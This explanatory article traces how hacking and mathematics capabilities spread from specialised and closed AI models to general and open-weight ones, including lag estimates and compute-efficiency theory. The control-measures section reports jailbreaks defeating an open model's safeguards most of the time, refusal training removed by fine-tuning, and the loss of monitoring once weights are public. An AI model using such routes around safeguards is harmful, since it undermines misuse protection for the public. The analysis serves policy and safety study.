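# How specialised AI capabilities spread into general-purpose and open-weight models

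## Specialised, general and open-weight AI, and what changes when a skill moves between them

Abilities developed in one artificial intelligence (AI) system tend to spread to others, a process researchers often call diffusion. The first system to do something new is often built for that one task or kept on servers that outsiders cannot reach. Months or years later, other models can do the same thing, including models that anyone can download. For most abilities, this is simply how the technology becomes cheap. For abilities that also help people do harm, such as breaking into computers, each step in the spread changes who can use the ability and who can stop its misuse.

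The skill of finding flaws in software has already moved most of the way from specialists to open-weight models. Some flaws let an intruder crash a machine or take control of it, and code that uses such a flaw is called an exploit. For decades, a small number of security experts did this work with the help of automated testing tools. Anyone could run the tools, but they missed many flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the video software FFmpeg had one flaw for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

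Claude Mythos Preview finally found it. Anthropic, a US AI developer, announced the model in April 2026, by which time it had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering. Anthropic did not put it on general sale. It gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so neither criminals nor small companies without an invitation could use the model. Anthropic reported that the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own code within a month.

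That August the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and then published the model for download, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it without an invitation. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) analysed it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and judged it strong at building complete exploits, like Mythos Preview. In one test, the models had to build a full exploit of a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to the figures Vonk (2026) reproduces in *Open weights, no brakes*.

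Researchers could already find many of the same bugs without a model of this class, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out. But more people can now find them, and they can search more code.

### Specialised or general, closed or open

A specialised AI system is built or trained for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or proving theorems. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Most of the familiar ones are large language models, which learn from text and produce text, including computer code.

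The line between specialised and general-purpose models is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, two models of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to many problems in biology. Under the definition above, both are specialised, because neither can summarise a contract or debug a program.

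Closed and open-weight models differ in who has access to their weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside a model and hold what it has learned. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls, such as a chat website. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" because developers who publish weights commonly hold back the training data and some of the code, and nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch without them. For the spread of a skill, the weights matter most, because training has already stored the skill in them.

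Both specialised and general systems can be open-weight or closed. Mythos Preview is general and closed, GLM-5.3 is general and open-weight, and Evo 2 is specialised and open-weight.

### Where a skill comes from

Developers make a general-purpose model in stages. The first and usually the most expensive is pretraining, in which they feed the model a huge and varied body of data and adjust its weights so that it learns to predict that data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond in a particular way.

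Post-training is whatever training comes after that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that succeed (for code, that can mean the program runs and passes its tests). Some developers also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Developers use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but a model can also develop dangerous skills at this stage. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and Z.ai wrote that the hacking ability grew faster than it had expected. A risky skill can therefore improve sharply without a new giant pretraining run, the stage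 that outsiders would find easiest to notice.

A harness, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. On its own, a language model produces text, but a harness lets it run a program, read the error and try again. Harnesses are also interchangeable. Z.ai ran its hacking tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, inside Claude Code, a harness made by its American competitor Anthropic.

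### The moves a capability can make

A skill can move from a specialised system to a general-purpose model. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines built specifically to find and patch software flaws. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning. This makes access to the skill harder to restrict. The maker of a narrow hacking tool can decide whom to sell it to, but the developer of a general model also has customers who want it for spreadsheets and web design. That developer must either withhold the whole model from them or find a way to block only the hacking.

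Skills also move from closed models to open-weight ones, even when the closed model's weights stay private, as Mythos Preview's did. Usually, another developer separately trains a model that reaches the same level. Distillation is a partial exception because it transfers some of what the closed model learned to the new one. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore does not prevent other models from gaining the same skill.

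Size also limits who can use an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, while a consumer graphics card typically has 32 gigabytes of memory or less. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, might halve the total to around 375 gigabytes, which would still fill more than ten cards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai has also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights. That is still several times too big for one card. So a company, a university or a criminal group that can rent a server can use the skill, but someone with one gaming computer cannot. Moving the skill to a model that runs on a single consumer card would remove that barrier too. The term "open-weight" covers models of very different sizes. Among the ten most downloaded text models on the sharing platform Hugging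 Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others.

A skill can make these moves in any order. Evo 2 was released with open weights, so its DNA capabilities became public without first appearing in a closed general model. A skill can also go from general back to specialised. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of a general model for security work, and in June 2026 Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Occasionally an open model scores higher than a closed one. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, Z.ai reports 84.5 for GLM-5.3 against 83.8 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. The difference is about ten of 1,507 tasks, which is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the open model trails.

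### Lag, and the difference between having a skill and using it

Lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of capability and the first model of another kind to match it. It is usually measured against the frontier, the highest level any model has reached at a given date. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

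Any estimate of the lag depends on the test. GLM-5.3 is level with Fable 5 at finding flaws, as measured by CyberGym, but far behind at exploiting them, scoring 54.4 against 78.0 on ExploitBench. The estimate also depends on whether it is measured to a model's announcement or to the release of its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For defenders who want to know how long they have to repair flaws, the relevant date is when the weights become available to download.

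A test score shows that a model has a skill under the conditions of the test, but it can overstate or understate how useful that skill is in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. For example, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulated company networks with no defenders fighting back and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. More time alone can also improve results. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 exploit tasks with two hours for each and 130 with six.

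What a model makes possible also depends on who uses it. Vonk relates that an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and chained them into a web page that could read files off a visitor's computer. Because a professional chose the target and set up the session, the case is better evidence of how much labour experts can now save than of what a beginner could do. The improvement an AI system makes to what a person can do is usually called uplift, and it can be large for one person and close to nothing for another using the same weights.

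### What a developer controls before and after release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, so every request passes through those machines. Most safeguards against misuse depend on this.

| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can scan requests and answers for signs of misuse | Nobody can watch private copies |
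| Vetting users | The developer decides who gets which abilities, and can ban accounts | Anyone with the hardware can run the model |
| Refusal training | Works together with filters and bans | Stays in the weights until someone trains it out |
| Patching | A fix reaches every user at once | A fix reaches only those who choose the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
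| Terms of use | The developer can cut off a user who breaks them | Only a licence remains, and it is hard to enforce |

Developers do restrict and withdraw access to their models. Since October 2026, Anthropic has sorted security professionals into three tiers of access and loosened its filters for those who qualify. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. One day later, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, so no government can now switch that model off in the same way.

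Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model and the company worked on its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary control with the standing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

The safeguards that come with a model's weights are weak. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic designed that comparison and competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion. It found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but said that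 users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Those users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

Some control remains after a model's weights are published, though Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button". A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can filter its customers' requests, but it cannot stop a customer from leaving and running the same file elsewhere. Licences are limited in a similar way: Meta's prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

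### What people gain from open weights

Much of the value of open weights comes from the developer's same loss of control. As Vonk puts it, a model on one's own machine cannot be taken away, repriced or quietly changed. Users of Fable 5 learned in June 2026 what can happen with a model they don't run themselves. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential records to an AI company. It can also fine-tune the model on its own material without relying on the developer to offer or continue that service.

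Open-weight models can also be cheaper. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. A buyer who sets up a private server will have different costs, and may save money only with enough work to keep the hardware busy.

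Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, because an interface shows only what the model writes. Some safety research depends on this. AISI warns that open release of dangerous models creates a lasting risk of misuse, but it also says that some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights.

The wider economic gain from open-weight models is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined it directly, and they infer it largely from older work on open-source software. They also report that GitHub, the code-sharing site, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

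Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, sometimes because a closed model's safeguards interfere with their work. A request to analyse an attacker's code can look much like a request to write malicious code. Anthropic anticipated this problem in April 2026, when it promised a programme that security professionals could apply to if its new safeguards affected their legitimate work. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server does not need such permission.

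## Theories of how AI capabilities spread

Anyone who wants a closed model's abilities but cannot get its weights has to train another model, and that keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) bases its theory of how AI abilities spread on this fall in price.

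### The compute-efficiency model

Compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. A developer who invests i dollars gets b = H(i) operations, where H is hardware price-performance. Those operations produce a model with performance p = A(b), where A is algorithmic efficiency. Pilz and colleagues call the combined function, p = A(H(i)), compute efficiency. Chipmakers improve H and researchers improve A, so the same investment gives a higher p each year.

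On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left. Reaching a given level of performance now takes less money, which is the access effect, and a given amount of money now buys more performance, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, so whatever makes a capability affordable for small developers also lets large developers reach higher performance.

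Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is what the model can do as a result, such as writing working code. Performance rises smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly, so the theory treats each capability as a performance threshold. A large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual might all start out unable to train a model with some Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor crosses the threshold first, then the company, then the individual. By then, the other two have models that can do much more.

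That order depends on three simplifying assumptions: everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and everyone can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues know that none of these assumptions is true and discuss what happens without them.

### How long smaller developers have to wait

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and the cost of repeating it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, repeating it costs $100 million divided by gᵗ. A developer with $10 million can repeat the run once gᵗ reaches 10, which takes 1/log₁₀(g) years. A developer with $1 million must wait until gᵗ reaches 100, which takes twice as long. If g is 10, the waits are one year and two years.

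The factor g is the yearly hardware gain multiplied by the yearly algorithmic gain. The hardware gain is easier to measure. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. If nothing else improved, the developer with $10 million would wait almost six years.

Estimates of the algorithmic part vary widely. For years the usual figure was a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. It came from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that covered only pretraining, up to 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this figure to illustrate the access effect with a run that needed 10,000 top-end chips in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives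 a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests onto one scale, estimates about six times, with a range from one to 50 times depending on the family of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes post-training and gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

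Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gave a still higher estimate. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of ten tests, Scher picked out the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. But individual lines ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold, because some rested on only a handful of models. One critic suspected that two models notorious for wasting compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. When Scher removed them, the average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic also worried that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, which is harder to dismiss. Scher's overall guess is a 20-fold fall a year,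 with an 80% range of two to 200.

Multiplying each algorithmic figure by 1.49 gives the following waits.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Yearly fall in cost | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 3.0× | 25 months | 51 months |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 4.5× | 18 months | 37 months |
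| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 8.9× | 13 months | 25 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 15× | 10 months | 20 months |
| 20× | Scher, overall guess | 30× | 8 months | 16 months |
| 60× | Scher, highest average | 89× | 6 months | 12 months |

The wait depends on the logarithm of g, so it varies much less than the rate does. The last rate is thirty times the first but shortens the wait only about fourfold. Even someone who distrusts the high estimates should expect costs to fall tenfold within about two years.

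These are still the earliest possible dates, because they are based only on the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs. A run might also take three months, during which the leader keeps improving.

Efficiency gains also differ between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. The compute needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when the comparison included small developers. A single g for the whole industry is therefore a simplification,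 and the wait depends a good deal on which developer is catching up.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest algorithmic improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. If this holds generally, a developer who shrinks a run to fit a small budget loses part of the saving. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and applying their results to real models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

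### Whether the leaders stay ahead

A tenfold gap in budget stays tenfold if spending is constant, but in practice leaders spend more each year. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier language models rises about 3.5-fold annually. In the 10× row of the table, the developer with $10 million repeats the leader's original run after ten months. By then, a leader on that trend is spending about $290 million, and the gap has grown from tenfold to 29-fold.

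Evidence on the returns to compute spending supports the performance effect. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. In their data, the compute used for the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while efficiency gains shared across the industry were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Better methods mattered more below the frontier, where they let developers build small models with abilities that had previously required large ones.

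A developer can stay ahead on a task only while there is room to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a richer developer can no longer do noticeably better. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, other developers catch up.

Many abilities have a ceiling on one measure and none on another. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, proved that if a measure has an upper limit, the gap between a developer with a fixed budget and one with exponentially growing spending eventually closes, provided both keep getting the shared efficiency gains. On a measure without a limit the gap generally persists. (The exception is a measure that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow indeed.)

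How far a follower appears to trail a leader depends on the measure, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the follower's model makes a mistake on one step in 100 and the leader's on one in 1,000. They complete a ten-step task about 90% and 99% of the time. If both models become ten times more reliable, those rates rise to about 99% and 99.9%, so the gap nearly disappears. But the length of task that each model has a 50% chance of finishing rises from about 70 steps to 700 for the follower and from about 700 to 7,000 for the leader. Either model is then good enough for short tasks, but a user with long ones still has reason to pay for the leader's.

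For dangerous capabilities, it matters which of these cases applies. If the harm comes from crossing a threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, then followers eventually cross it too, and the leader's extra skill does not remove the danger. Fogelson and colleagues think other quantities may have no ceiling, including how many targets an attacker can hit and how well an attack adapts to live defenders. Their theorem is about the long run and gives no dates. Gaps that eventually close usually widen first, possibly for years.

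### Large general models and small specialised ones

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, because such capabilities probably need high performance. High performance needs a lot of compute, which few developers can afford.

Hacking capabilities have so far spread roughly as the theory predicts. One of the largest spenders built Claude Mythos Preview and learned what it could do before outsiders had access. However, the forecast concerns a high level of skill, since specialised machines competed in DARPA's hacking contest a decade earlier. GLM-5.3 fits the theory slightly less well because its gain in hacking came from post-training alone, though training its base model still required compute.

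In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues make an exception for biology. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI developed in the same year, took roughly a thousand times more. GPT-3's compute cost at least $4.6 million, so at the same price per operation, AlphaFold's would have cost about $5,000. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a specialised model that predicts how a virus's proteins interact with a host could be similarly cheap to train, and could help someone develop a biological weapon.

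If so, the table of waits does not apply to it. A university department, or even an individual, could afford the training run on the first day. The obstacles are data and expertise, and neither is very hard to overcome. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the system's much better successor, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

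AlphaFold shows that a powerful specialised model can be cheap, but not that such a model can give someone a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack, because building a working weapon takes much more than knowing a protein's shape. The claim about dangerous abilities was a conjecture when Pilz and colleagues included it in their exception.

### Sutton and Drexler on specialisation

How much the exception matters depends on whether specialised systems have a future. Debate on that question usually starts from two 2019 essays, which support different answers.

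Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI researchers have repeated the same mistake over 70 years. They build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a cruder method that can use more computation overtakes it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the earlier statistical methods. Sutton reasons that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it improves without anyone having a new idea. In the terms of Pilz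 and colleagues, hand-built knowledge raises performance at today's computing budget but reduces the gains from larger budgets later.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, which can produce very narrow systems. People often misread it as saying that general-purpose models will replace specialised ones. Deep Blue, the 1997 program, could only play chess. AlphaFold also fits Sutton's argument, because it learned from data on a great many proteins, yet it only predicts protein structures. The argument favours a single model that does everything only if training on many tasks together beats spending the same compute on one, and the essay offers no evidence for that.

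*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the services people want from AI, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. None of these services needs every ability. A system optimised hard for translation may draw on broad knowledge of the world, but any computation it uses for anything else is wasted. Drexler therefore expected AI to grow as a widening collection of services, some of which would build new services on request. Together they could do any task, without any single system having to do them all. Developers could also test the parts separately, reuse the good ones and use one to check another.

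Drexler argued mainly against the idea that advanced AI must be a single self-improving agent with its own goals, so a broad language model that answers questions does not refute his framework. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later retrospective, extends the framework to large language models on these grounds. Drexler also thought the same technology could be used to build single general agents, and he expected that someone would do so unless others actively prevented it.

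Since 2019, general models have acquired hacking capabilities, which fits the further claim that Sutton's argument needed, but protein prediction has stayed mostly with specialised systems. Narrow training also still helps. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a mathematics test, efficiency varied 186-fold between individual models, compared with 41-fold on a broad test. They interpret this as a sign that some developers had targeted mathematics specifically.

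How dangerous skills spread depends on whether abilities are combined in one model, as hacking and office work are in a general model. If abilities stay in separate services, each will spread at its own price and on its own schedule, and the cheap biological model will no longer be an exception.

### Copying, theft and release

GLM-5.3 offers a rough check of the theory. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. At Epoch AI's best-guess rate, a developer with a tenth of the budget needs about ten months to catch up. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building Chrome exploits only four months after Mythos Preview was announced, and Barry estimated the broader lag at six to seven months. The spending figures cover whole companies rather than the two training runs, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some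 time before announcing it. Still, the gap closed sooner than the theory suggests, and the likely explanations are the routes that its third assumption excludes.

Developers who are behind can learn from the leaders. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other developers had their own. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the o1 figure is close to a guess. Knowing that something works helps followers avoid a lot of failed experiments. They can also train on a leader's outputs, the distillation described earlier, and Scher's high estimates of efficiency gains already include some of that. But leaders learn from followers too, because they can read everything that open developers publish. Epoch AI doubts that all this copying makes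 up for having a tenth of the compute.

Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, but do not estimate how likely any of them is to succeed. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Someone who steals a closed model's weights also gets the current frontier capabilities, rather than those of a year earlier.

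A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone access to it at once, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. The cost of access drops in a day from the price of training the model to the price of running it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes a single cluster of a few chips.

### Computation spent while the model runs

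The formula p = A(H(i)) includes only the money a developer spends on training. Since 2024, developers have also spent money after training to improve performance, by letting a model reason for longer or try many times. Suppose a model can write a working exploit in 1% of attempts and a program can check each one. If the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give a 95% chance.

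Real returns are lower, partly because some problems are far harder than others and more attempts at an impossible one achieve nothing. Fogelson and colleagues say that results commonly improve steadily over a wide range and then flatten out. In Z.ai's exploit tests, tripling GLM-5.3's time raised its score by only about a quarter.

A threshold for Capability X no longer corresponds to one level of training. A weaker model that uses a lot of compute when it runs may cross the threshold when a stronger model making a single quick attempt does not, so two people with the same downloaded weights can get quite different capabilities from them. Developers can also trade training compute against the compute needed to run a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more compute in training can reduce the compute needed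 to run a model by about a factor of ten.

Falling running costs also widen access. The same paper estimates that the price of running open-weight models, at a fixed score on a test of hard science questions, falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Raw prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. An attack that takes thousands of attempts, and that only a government could afford when a model comes out, may therefore be within a criminal group's budget a year or two later, even if nobody trains a better model.

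## Case histories: from specialised system to general model to open weights

Mathematics and programming contests are good for checking the theory against real dates, because the organisers set new problems on a known day and publish the scores. The dates that matter for each skill are when a specialised system first reached a given level, when a general-purpose model matched it, and when an open-weight model did. Protein prediction has similar dates but skips one of these steps.

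### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school students six hard problems worth seven points each. Specialised systems were the first to do well on such problems. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024), published in January 2024, presented AlphaGeometry, which only proves theorems in plane geometry. A neural network suggests additions to the diagram, such as an extra point, and a second program uses fixed rules of deduction to work out what follows. Very few human geometry proofs are in a form that a machine can check, so the researchers used a program to generate millions of theorems and proofs for training.

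That July, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaGeometry 2 and a new system, AlphaProof, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's olympiad. Their score was good enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold, as Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with an automatic checker. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, it would start from the facts a = 2k and b = 2m, and the goal would be to find a whole number n for which a + b = 2n. One move is to propose n = k + m. Lean then replaces the goal with a simpler one, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which a standard algebra command can finish. An invalid move produces an error. AlphaProof searches through sequences of moves much as a chess program does, using a neural network to suggest promising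 moves. It learns from the sequences that end in a complete proof. Nature Asia (2025) reports that its training data included 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the system can practise on its own proofs indefinitely without learning from invalid ones. But somebody has to translate each problem into Lean first, as human experts did for the 2024 olympiad. The search is also slow. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the silver-level result took days of computation, while students get nine hours.

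A general reasoning model reads problems and writes arguments in ordinary language, so it needs no translation and can use any idea from its training, including ideas that nobody has put into Lean. But no simple program can confirm that its argument is sound, which made it hard to train models to write proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers had been rewarding models for correct final answers. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final number. Models trained this way often wrote invalid proofs and then judged them valid.

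General models overtook the specialised systems within a year. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 olympiad, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. That was enough for gold. Both used language models that worked in prose from start to finish, and each solved five problems completely.

Much of this ability was already present in models that anyone could pay to use. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote a harness in which a model drafts a proof, looks for errors and revises it. With this harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. When Huang and Yang simply took the best of 32 attempts, the same models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. (GPT-5 came out about three weeks after the contest,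 so its result is slightly weaker evidence than the other two.)

The first open-weight model at this level was DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in November 2025, four months after the closed models. Like them, it solved five of the six 2025 problems. It scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates where the best human score was 90.

DeepSeek solved the training problem by training a language model to check proofs in place of Lean. Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with small gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and DeepSeek rewarded the model for giving the same grades. But the model could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the fault, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. It then used the improved grader to reward a model for writing good proofs. By the last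 two rounds of training, the models were labelling new proofs without human help.

The finished model also needs a lot of computation during the contest. For each hard problem, it starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 gradings before any revision. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a specialised maths model, although DeepSeek built it on a general base model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the first general-purpose model with open weights to reach the same score, came out four days later. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it uses some of DeepSeekMath-V2's techniques. By March 2026, size was also less of an obstacle. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that scored 35 on the same problems with only 30 billion weights. After quantisation, a model of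 that size fits on a single consumer graphics card, though one card would take a long time to make thousands of attempts.

All these open-weight results came months after the contest, when solutions to the 2025 problems were already online, and none of the developers had official olympiad graders. NVIDIA's next result is better evidence because the company officially entered the 2026 olympiad, with problems nobody had seen. Moshkov and colleagues used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion weights. One was the ordinary release, and the other two had extra training in mathematics, partly on proofs written by another open-weight model. The system scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold.

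It took 1,464 chip-hours to find all the proofs it submitted. The full run took about 4,800, which comes to about $24,000 at an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. Training the specialist versions cost far more (the reinforcement learning alone used 1,088 chips at a time), but NVIDIA has published them, so others can use them without paying for the training.

Moshkov and colleagues also found that their automatic graders scored too high. Both the grader inside the system and a separate panel of models gave the submission about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The difference came from problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. If the gold cutoff had been 31, the automatic scores would have indicated gold when the official result was silver.

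Other systems also got full marks at the same olympiad, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. Huawei announced a perfect score on 21 July 2026, and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced one the same week. Both have a claim to be first. As 钟 (Zhong, 2026) explains in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, Huawei entered an agent built for contests rather than a general-purpose model, and the agent can call on algebra and geometry software. RedNote describes its dots-note-3.0 as the first large language model with an official perfect score.

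Specialised and more general systems thus reached the top score within days of each other. Informal evidence also suggests that the skill was already widespread. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that an American investor gave the problems to four systems, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and said on LinkedIn that each scored 42 points. Olympiad officials did not grade the answers.

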